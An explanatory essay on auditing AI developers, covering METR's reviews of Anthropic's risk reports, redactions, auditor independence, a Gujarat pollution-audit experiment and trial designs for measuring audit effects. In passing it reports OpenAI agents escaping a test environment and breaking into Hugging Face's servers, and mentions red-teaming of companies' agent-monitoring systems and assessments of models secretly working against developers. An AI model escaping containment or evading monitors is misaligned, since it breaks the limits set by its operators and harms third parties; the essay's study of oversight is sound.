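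METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this survey evidence inadequate. The crucial question was whether modest improvements to the software around the model could turn it into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of less than 50%. Even if all 16 people had chosen that answer and been right, the chance could have been 2% or 45%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

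The way Anthropic ran the survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that the company would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. The heading above the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Even so, three of the 16 at first said such a substitute was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic later asked these five what they had meant. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, explaining that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly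 answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

METR had two broader doubts. Its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects in their own work. It also thought Anthropic was asking about the wrong danger point, because AI could advance much faster if AI systems ran all the experiments, even if humans still chose the direction of research and nobody had been fully replaced.

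METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's evidence were all it had. It had also run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion without endorsing the methods behind it. Anthropic did not have good grounds for the conclusion, and the same methods could easily give a wrong answer about a more capable model. METR would also find it harder to make up for poor evidence about an unreleased model, because it would not have months of public use to examine.

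### Two reviews of the same report

METR gave Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it handed over two finished reviews, an original that assessed Anthropic's report as it stood that day and an updated version that assessed the report as METR expected it to read after Anthropic made some corrections.

METR left two objections out of the updated review. The significant one was that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The minor one was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, but Anthropic's report left out "modest", which made the result sound stronger than it was. Anthropic could correct both in a few minutes. All the objections to the survey's design remained, because Anthropic could not redesign the survey after people had answered it.

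METR published both reviews and recommended the original, because it covers the report "as originally received". In the summary of the updated review, METR says it had no complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence, and it mentions the missing answer only in a footnote and the appendix. The updated review is still useful to readers of Anthropic's corrected report who wonder why METR objects to a sentence that it doesn't contain. METR had given the same advice in March about its two reviews of the sabotage report (METR, 2026).

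Publishing both versions largely solves the problem of a developer that sees a draft finding, fixes the fault and asks the auditor to drop it. Anthropic gets credit for the correction, and the original finding stays on the record. But this depended on Anthropic's cooperation, because the company could have vetoed publication of METR's reviews and chose not to.

The three reviews compare as follows. For the two from 2026, the earlier number is the later number plus the number of objections METR listed as removed.

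| Review published | Significant issues, earlier version | Significant issues, later version | Minor issues, earlier version | Minor issues, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

These figures are not reliable evidence of a trend, because the reports differ in length and subject, and METR decides what counts as a single issue.

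### Looking for changes in practice

The best candidate for reform in these reviews is the pressure on the chain of thought. METR originally recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had suggested steps toward this for future models. Its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 had also described how it addressed the problem in several models.

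METR called the suggested steps promising but didn't say it had checked them. Anthropic might have taken them without METR, because researchers from across the industry had already published a joint paper on how easily developers could lose the ability to monitor models' reasoning.

A repair is easier to trace to an outsider who has tried to break something. For example, METR (2026) reported that one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for flaws in how the company monitors its internal AI agents, and that Anthropic had since patched some of the flaws he found.

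OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misbehaviour. The two could read the company's code and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

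OpenAI later told METR that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), but METR hasn't checked this. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system when the two testers arrived, so they can't take credit for every improvement since July.

Government testers have prompted repairs too. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI wrote that the American testers found security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that it fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. Anthropic wrote that one discovery led it to restructure some of its safeguards instead of only blocking the particular attack.

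In all these cases the outsider very probably caused the repair, because the company fixed a specific flaw soon after someone pointed it out. A software patch may also last without continued attention, at least until the company replaces the software. But most of the evidence that the repairs worked comes from the companies. A repaired flaw is also weaker evidence of reform than a change in how the company looks for flaws, and only Anthropic's restructuring clearly went beyond the faults the testers had found.

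### Four companies in one month

When a developer keeps fixing things during an assessment, it is hard to say what the assessment describes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoids this problem by covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed window, from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one about all four. Each company could decide which of its secrets appeared in the public report but had no right to approve the rest.

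Because the window is fixed, a repair in April doesn't change the findings for March. If METR repeats the exercise, as it tentatively plans to do in late 2026, readers will be able to compare the same companies at two points in time.

METR also assessed each company as a whole and didn't tie the assessment to a model release, so a developer couldn't control the timing through its release dates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that, for risks from misaligned AI, assessing a company periodically is much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model when it's released.

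However, any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. A company that expected to come out badly could have left without readers knowing. If a company is missing from the next round, it may likewise have left because its practices had become worse.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors learn a lot from talking to staff, and staff may talk less if they think they could lose their jobs for it. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised this possibility. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine its records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

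About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had access only because the IT department hadn't removed it when she asked.

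OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI didn't publish the details, and METR declined to comment.

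In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they worried that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the rules on contact with outsiders while OpenAI was still working them out. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone dismissed in October, everyone else had to guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

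These accounts don't establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. The company may have enforced a reasonable rule against people who happened to work with an auditor, or it may have punished them for being too open with one. Both sides have an interest in defending their actions.

The fear could spread whichever account is true. An engineer who knows that METR's contact lost his job, but not why, may decide to say as little as possible to the next auditor. The auditor might not notice, because an engineer who keeps quiet about a problem can give the same answers as one with nothing to report. This is plausible, but the letter is evidence only of what three former employees feared. Nobody has published evidence on whether the remaining staff tell outsiders less than they used to.

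The dismissals also came too late to affect what staff said during the Hugging Face investigation or the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring. Any chilling effect on audits would appear in later ones. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The three had feared that OpenAI might cut METR off, but METR was one of the four, so that hasn't happened.

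But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the new programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. If the assessors hear less from OpenAI's staff than METR did in the summer, the narrower access could explain it as easily as fear.

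## Do pay and closeness change what the auditor reports?

Auditors, like staff, have a reason to keep quiet about a problem, since they may lose the client if they report it. The best test of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the rules for choosing, paying and checking the auditors at about half of 473 plants, then measured the effect on the reports and on pollution.

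### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the air and water, and send the results to the plant and the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

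Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably making up at least part of their results.

The researchers made four changes for the plants in the experimental group:

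- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

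The colleges also checked some plants under the old rules, where 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, these false readings were 80% less common, a drop of 23 percentage points.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The researchers measured this in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit, so the plants hadn't just cleaned up for the auditor's visits.

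Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time (15 of the 34 firms in the second year). When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules, they found that the same firm reported more truthfully about plants it had been assigned than about plants that had hired it. The experiment therefore didn't work by attracting more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on each other. With a higher fee but no checks, auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. With checks but no random assignment of auditors to plants, auditors would still have had a reason to seem lenient, since plants could choose whom to hire the next year. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but it doesn't come from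 a randomized comparison.

### From an honest report to a cleaner factory

An auditor who finds a fault has to decide whether to report it. The auditee has to decide whether to repair it, and will take into account what the auditor is likely to do. If both care only about money, their choices look like this:

auditor reports the fault if: chance of being caught hiding it × cost of being caught > business lost by reporting it

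auditee repairs the fault if: chance that the auditor reports it × cost of the finding > cost of the repair

Suppose an AI developer rushes its release reviews. Fixing them would cost $2 million, and a published finding about them would cost $10 million in lost customers. The auditor would lose $1 million in future contracts by reporting the problem, and $10 million if someone exposed a cover-up. If the chance of exposure is 5%, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $500,000, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the auditor keeps quiet. The developer expects this and leaves its reviews as they are, so the audit improves only the developer's record.

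Now suppose that someone else repeats a fifth of all audits and always exposes a cover-up. The expected cost of keeping quiet rises to at least $2 million, so the auditor reports the fault. The developer can now avoid a $10 million loss by spending $2 million, so it fixes its reviews, even though the penalty for bad reviews hasn't changed and nobody has taught it how to hold better ones.

In Gujarat, the random assignment and flat fee reduced what an auditor could lose by being honest, and the colleges' checks made lying riskier. The pollution board was already willing to punish plants when it had good evidence. Its files for the plants in the study recorded 4,269 actions after inspections, ranging from warning letters to orders to cut off the electricity. If the regulator had been passive, more accurate reports might not have reduced pollution.

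### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the evaluators they let in, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

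Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto its conclusions.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. METR is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does use large amounts of free computing, which the companies provide through access to their models.

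| | Gujarat, usual rules | Gujarat, experiment | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic |
| Who sets the scope? | The regulations | The regulations | METR and Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped one check |
| Can the auditee get rid of the auditor? | Yes, by hiring another | No | Yes, by ending its access |

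The dropped check concerned how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic withdrew it partway through METR's autumn assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a company that can narrow an audit's scope can avoid a bad finding without pressuring the auditor. METR was at least able to tell readers that the check had been planned.

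OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

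Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's 12 September promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. The assessors get only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the September accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise, which looks to Mowshowitz like a retreat. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

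An employee might come across a problem in a project that nobody had thought to mention, whereas an assessor with limited access can find problems only in the material OpenAI provides. This limit matters less for METR's first assessment, because OpenAI can't choose a flattering training run if METR is to examine the largest one, and METR sets its own priorities within that run.

Apollo's terms are the clearest about publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

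Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reads the alarms from one monitoring system. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't verify it from the logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits the audit's conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing office gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence its staff provide, which is awkward so soon after the dismissal of METR's contact at OpenAI.

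### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's staff began working at Anthropic two months before the October announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on computing power, test scores and the use of AI.

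METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions but leaves out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it said it redacted this evidence because the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster.

That reason is sensible, especially in a report about AI development getting faster, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because the same redactions protect its commercial secrets. Readers can't tell whether any of the redactions also spared the company embarrassment.

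METR had some protection against misleading redactions. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether any finding depended heavily on that material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

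The evidence that remains public is compatible with a much smaller change. It rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests:

| Analysis of the index | Speed of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

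A reader who finds the lowest of these figures most convincing cannot check whether the redacted evidence should change their mind. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing all the evidence would have let other experts interpret it themselves, though it might not have settled the question, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations uncertain.

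Redaction therefore makes the auditor's independence more important. Outsiders can use public evidence to catch an auditor who has been too lenient, but when the evidence is redacted, they have to decide whether to trust the auditor.

In this case, the published conclusions weren't especially favorable to Anthropic. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

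METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of that risk report. In public, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

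An auditor who had seen only the public report would have missed this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all. He also wants Congress to demand the full version, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A legislature that could demand the full version would not have to trust METR's summary or Anthropic's choice of redactions.

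### Can an auditor get too close?

An auditor is captured when it starts to serve the interests of the company it audits, or to see the company's problems as the company does. This can happen without a bribe, because auditors who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to like them, accept their explanations too easily, or hope to work there.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers the title question with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence standards for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit, for example, would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

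SE Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The most important difference here is that Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't remove its supervisor.

A more specific conflict arose during the autumn assessment. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Readers can take the conflict into account because it was disclosed, but they can't know from the disclosure whether anyone softened a sentence in a draft.

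The best evidence that relationships affect METR's reports is METR's own account. METR stands by the conclusions of its report on four companies in early 2026, but it wrote there that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. For example, it challenged a redaction only if the missing material was fairly important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

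Most of those choices are defensible individually, since a careful auditor should leave out weak claims. But METR doesn't say whether it applied the same test to weak claims that made a company look good. If it didn't, the report would be slightly too favourable even if every sentence were true.

Keeping auditors at a distance creates a different problem, because they must rely on documents the developer chose to write and hand over. An outsider reading Anthropic's public report in August would have known less about the company's estimates than its own managers did. Asking staff a second time was also useful in METR's earlier reviews, since that was how Anthropic discovered its mistake about pressure on the chain of thought.

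Distance doesn't guarantee independence either. Gujarat's auditors were supposed to spend about three days a year at each plant, and some apparently spent less. They had little time to become friendly with the staff, but they still wrote what the plants wanted because the plants chose and paid them.

The experiment is less informative about the effect of friendship. Duflo and colleagues cite an argument by Bazerman, Loewenstein and others that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. Better incentives made Gujarat's auditors more truthful, which suggests that bias isn't inevitable. But the new rules assigned auditors to plants at random, so many probably had no attachment to the plant they were checking. Nobody has run a similar experiment on auditors who have spent months inside a company.

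When auditing AI developers, the risk of capture is worth taking as long as so much of the evidence is internal. The risk would be smaller if evaluators rotated between companies, as the Gujarat rules required even before the experiment, and if a company couldn't end their access after a bad report.

### When the developer pays

METR's independence from company money is unusual, and future AI auditors may not share it. The companies that signed the September accord are due to hire external auditors by the end of December. If each company picks its own auditor and negotiates the fee, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's usual system, though the auditors will be better known and have more reputation to lose.

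Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's study of credit ratings, which compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency for its ratings, while investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. The comparison wasn't randomised, but its findings are consistent with the Gujarat results.

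Several of the sources on payment have a stake in the answer. METR calls its independent funding crucial to its work and asks for donations on the same page. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate or depend on them financially, and it benefits if the public trusts the evaluators it has chosen. Duflo and colleagues helped design the reform they tested. Their evidence is still the strongest of the three, because the new rules applied to randomly chosen plants and engineers measured the pollution.

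An auditor that refuses payment still has an incentive to please the developer, because it could lose access instead of business. An evaluator without access to the leading companies has little to publish, and may find it harder to raise donations or recruit staff. METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An unpaid evaluator with access to one company may therefore be less free to criticise it than a paid evaluator whom the company can't dismiss.

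The Gujarat remedy would also be hard to copy in full. The researchers had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have both turned to METR. In Gujarat, an engineering college could measure the same chimney ten days later and calculate the auditor's error. Nobody can do the same for a judgement that research is going about twice as fast, so there is no obvious way to pay the auditor for accuracy.

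## How can the effect of an audit be measured?

A researcher can check an auditor's findings on release reviews by independently examining some of the same reviews, much as the engineers in Gujarat checked pollution readings. Measuring how much the audit changed the reviews is harder. If the auditor finds more proper reviews this year than last, the cause may be reform, an observation effect, gaming or an improvement that would have happened anyway. A before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish between these causes.

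### Improvement that was coming anyway

In late 2015 the US government introduced a measure of how well hospitals treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* studied 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals, from two years before the change to two years after. Doctors immediately ordered more of the blood tests that the measure covered, but deaths didn't fall. Doctors' use of broad-spectrum antibiotics also rose, but it had been rising at the same rate before the change, so simply comparing the two periods would have wrongly credited the measure with the increase.

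The researchers avoided this by estimating the earlier trend and looking for a break in it. That method needs a long run of earlier data, and it fails if another event, such as the 2026 alarm over escaped AI models, affects the trend at the same time.

*Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* (Chen, Hemming and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of general improvement a "rising tide". People tend to evaluate a remedy when many people are already worried about the problem, so organisations outside the study improve too. In one hospital safety programme, nurses became much better at monitoring patients, but nurses at hospitals outside the programme improved just as much.

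The effect of an audit can be measured by comparing audited teams with a control group of similar unaudited teams. If the audited teams improve by 12 points and the control group improves by 5, the general trend probably explains 5 of the 12 points. The teams to audit should be chosen by lottery, as factories in California were.

If every team must have an audit eventually, the lottery can decide the order instead. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes a trial that introduces a change to one group after another in random order and uses the groups still waiting as the comparison. Without a lottery, managers might put their best-prepared teams first.

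*Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment* (Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues, 2020) used this design in 24 Norwegian hospitals. Six teams each inspected four hospitals, and a computer randomly set the order of the teams. The researchers used patient records from before the inspections were announced, just before each visit, and 8 and 14 months after it. After the inspections, the odds that a patient received antibiotics within an hour were about twice as high. Deaths also fell, but that change was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the calendar year.

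The records from before the announcement are especially useful because hospitals had two to six months' notice of a visit, so a difference between the first two samples could show how much they prepared. The later samples are less informative about lasting reform because the hospitals were still being monitored, with inspectors returning to check the records at 8 and 14 months.

### When taking a baseline changes the result

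A researcher might interview reviewers before an audit to find out how good their reviews are. The interviews could prompt the reviewers to read test results more carefully. Comparing audited and unaudited teams removes this effect if it is the same in both groups. But the interviews might also change how people respond to the audit, as Campbell feared pretests could. For example, the audit may achieve less if the interviews have already led reviewers to make the easy improvements.

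The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design in 1949 that can detect this. It uses four groups, chosen at random, and measures all of them at the end:

| | Interviewed beforehand | Not interviewed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | A | B |
| Not audited | C | D |

If each letter stands for the share of reviews that a group does properly at the end, then:

effect of the audit after interviews = A − C

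effect of the audit without interviews = B − D

effect of the interviews alone = C − D

The audit's effect depends on the interviews if A − C differs from B − D. An ordinary trial has only groups A and C, so it can't test for this difference.

McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, found ten suitable studies that used Solomon's design. Two of them seem to point in opposite directions:

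| What the programme promoted | Effect with a baseline assessment | Effect without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening among Cherokee women | 71% − 65% = 6 points | 76% − 63% = 13 points |
| Condom use among Norwegian students | 70% − 51% = 19 points | 43% − 52% = −9 points |

Neither result is strong evidence. The difference in the screening study wasn't statistically significant, and the effect in the Norwegian study had largely faded after a year. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were too few good studies to say whether baseline assessments bias trials.

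Solomon's design also needs many more participants, because it has four groups instead of two. The MERIT guidance for health trials (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021, *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*) therefore recommends it only when there are several signs of a serious problem. Measuring less, or using records that people keep anyway, is usually better.

### How much does asking matter?

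Psychologists have run many trials of whether asking people about a behaviour changes it. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would normally do something, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 60%.

Later evidence points to a smaller effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06, which would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to between 52% and 53%. Six of the trials had published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. Their average effect was −0.02, or practically nothing. There were also signs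 that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

The average can hide cases where asking questions changes what people do. *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) reports five field studies in which researchers randomly chose whom to survey and measured later behaviour without relying on self-reports. Surveys increased the use of water treatment and the take-up of medical insurance, but not borrowing. Frequent questions about diarrhoea also distorted the estimated benefit of cleaner water, which is the kind of error Solomon worried about.

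An auditor's questions may well have a larger effect than these surveys, because the people answering know that someone will judge their work. Reviewers who are asked when they received the test results can guess what the auditor thinks is right.

Measurement can also affect the control group. If researchers interview unaudited reviewers as an auditor would, those reviewers have had part of an audit, and the study will underestimate the audit's effect. French and colleagues give the example of a trial that uses pedometers both to encourage walking and to measure it. They recommend measuring both groups in the same way, with methods that don't resemble the programme under study.

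### Measurements that people don't notice

A hidden measurement can separate people's usual behavior from what they do because of the auditor. French and colleagues cite evidence that people walk more when they wear a pedometer they can read, but not when it is sealed and researchers call it a "posture monitor". Similarly, researchers could take a hidden sample of release reviews the auditor had not asked about, and judge from the file logs and messages whether the reviewers had done the work.

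Records from before anyone knew about a study are even better. *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity to the measurement* (König, Pasko and colleagues, 2024) compared the daily steps of 252 adults who already tracked them, using the two weeks before they joined the study and the two weeks after. Their daily steps didn't change. They kept using their own devices, so the only new element was that researchers would see the figures. The result doesn't show that engineers would ignore an auditor, because a low step count carried no commercial risk, but the method would suit any company that keeps logs.

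Surprise visits are another option when no records exist. In *Can Simple Psychological Interventions Increase Preventive Health Investment?*, researchers tested households' water for chlorine without warning. They did 68% of the tests on their first day in a village, before word could spread, and found no sign that households tested later had more chlorine.

To see whether an improvement lasts, researchers need another hidden sample after the auditor has left.

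### Splitting a 35-point gain

This invented example combines these methods. A large developer has many product teams, and a lottery determines which are audited. The table gives the share of release reviews that teams did properly. All the figures except the auditor's come from hidden samples.

| | Audited teams | Unaudited teams |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 60% | 60% |
| During the audit, according to the auditor | 95% | Not recorded |
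| During the audit, hidden sample | 90% | 65% |
| Six months later, hidden sample | 72% | 65% |

The auditor's figure is 35 points above the starting level. It splits into four parts:

| Part of the gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 95 − 90 | 5 |
| Improvement that faded | 90 − 72 | 18 |
| General trend | 65 − 60 | 5 |
| Lasting effect of the audit | 72 − 65 | 7 |
| Total | 95 − 60 | 35 |

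The audit's lasting effect is a fifth of the apparent gain. The hidden sample identifies the 5 points that came from changes in reporting rather than better reviews, and the later sample identifies the 18 points that faded. Comparison with the unaudited teams separates the audit's effect from the trend that would have occurred anyway.

The calculation doesn't show why each part arose. The 5 points of reporting could come from gaming or from an honest mistake by the auditor. The 18 points are probably an observation effect, but some could be real reform that collapsed when a good manager left. The remaining 7 points have lasted six months but might not last two years.

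They might also be due to chance. If each of the last two percentages came from 50 reviews, the 7-point difference would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Reducing the margin to 7 points would take about 340 reviews in each group, or more if reviews by the same team tend to be similar.

### What is possible with so few developers?

Comparing whole companies is much harder, because there are only a handful. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) simulated a treatment that had no effect, with 100 untreated units for comparison. A standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% of the time with five. The test compares treated units with each other to estimate how much they vary, which it can't do when only one company has been audited.

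If a lottery chose the companies, researchers can use it to test the result. They calculate the difference between audited and unaudited companies, then recalculate it for every other way the lottery could have turned out. With six companies, of which three are audited, there are:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 possible draws

There are 20 ways to choose three of six companies for an audit. If audits had no effect, the actual choice would still produce the largest difference of all 20 by chance 5% of the time. If only one of the six is audited, that chance is 17%, however well the company does. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) develops a related test that works well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups, provided each group contains a lot of data.

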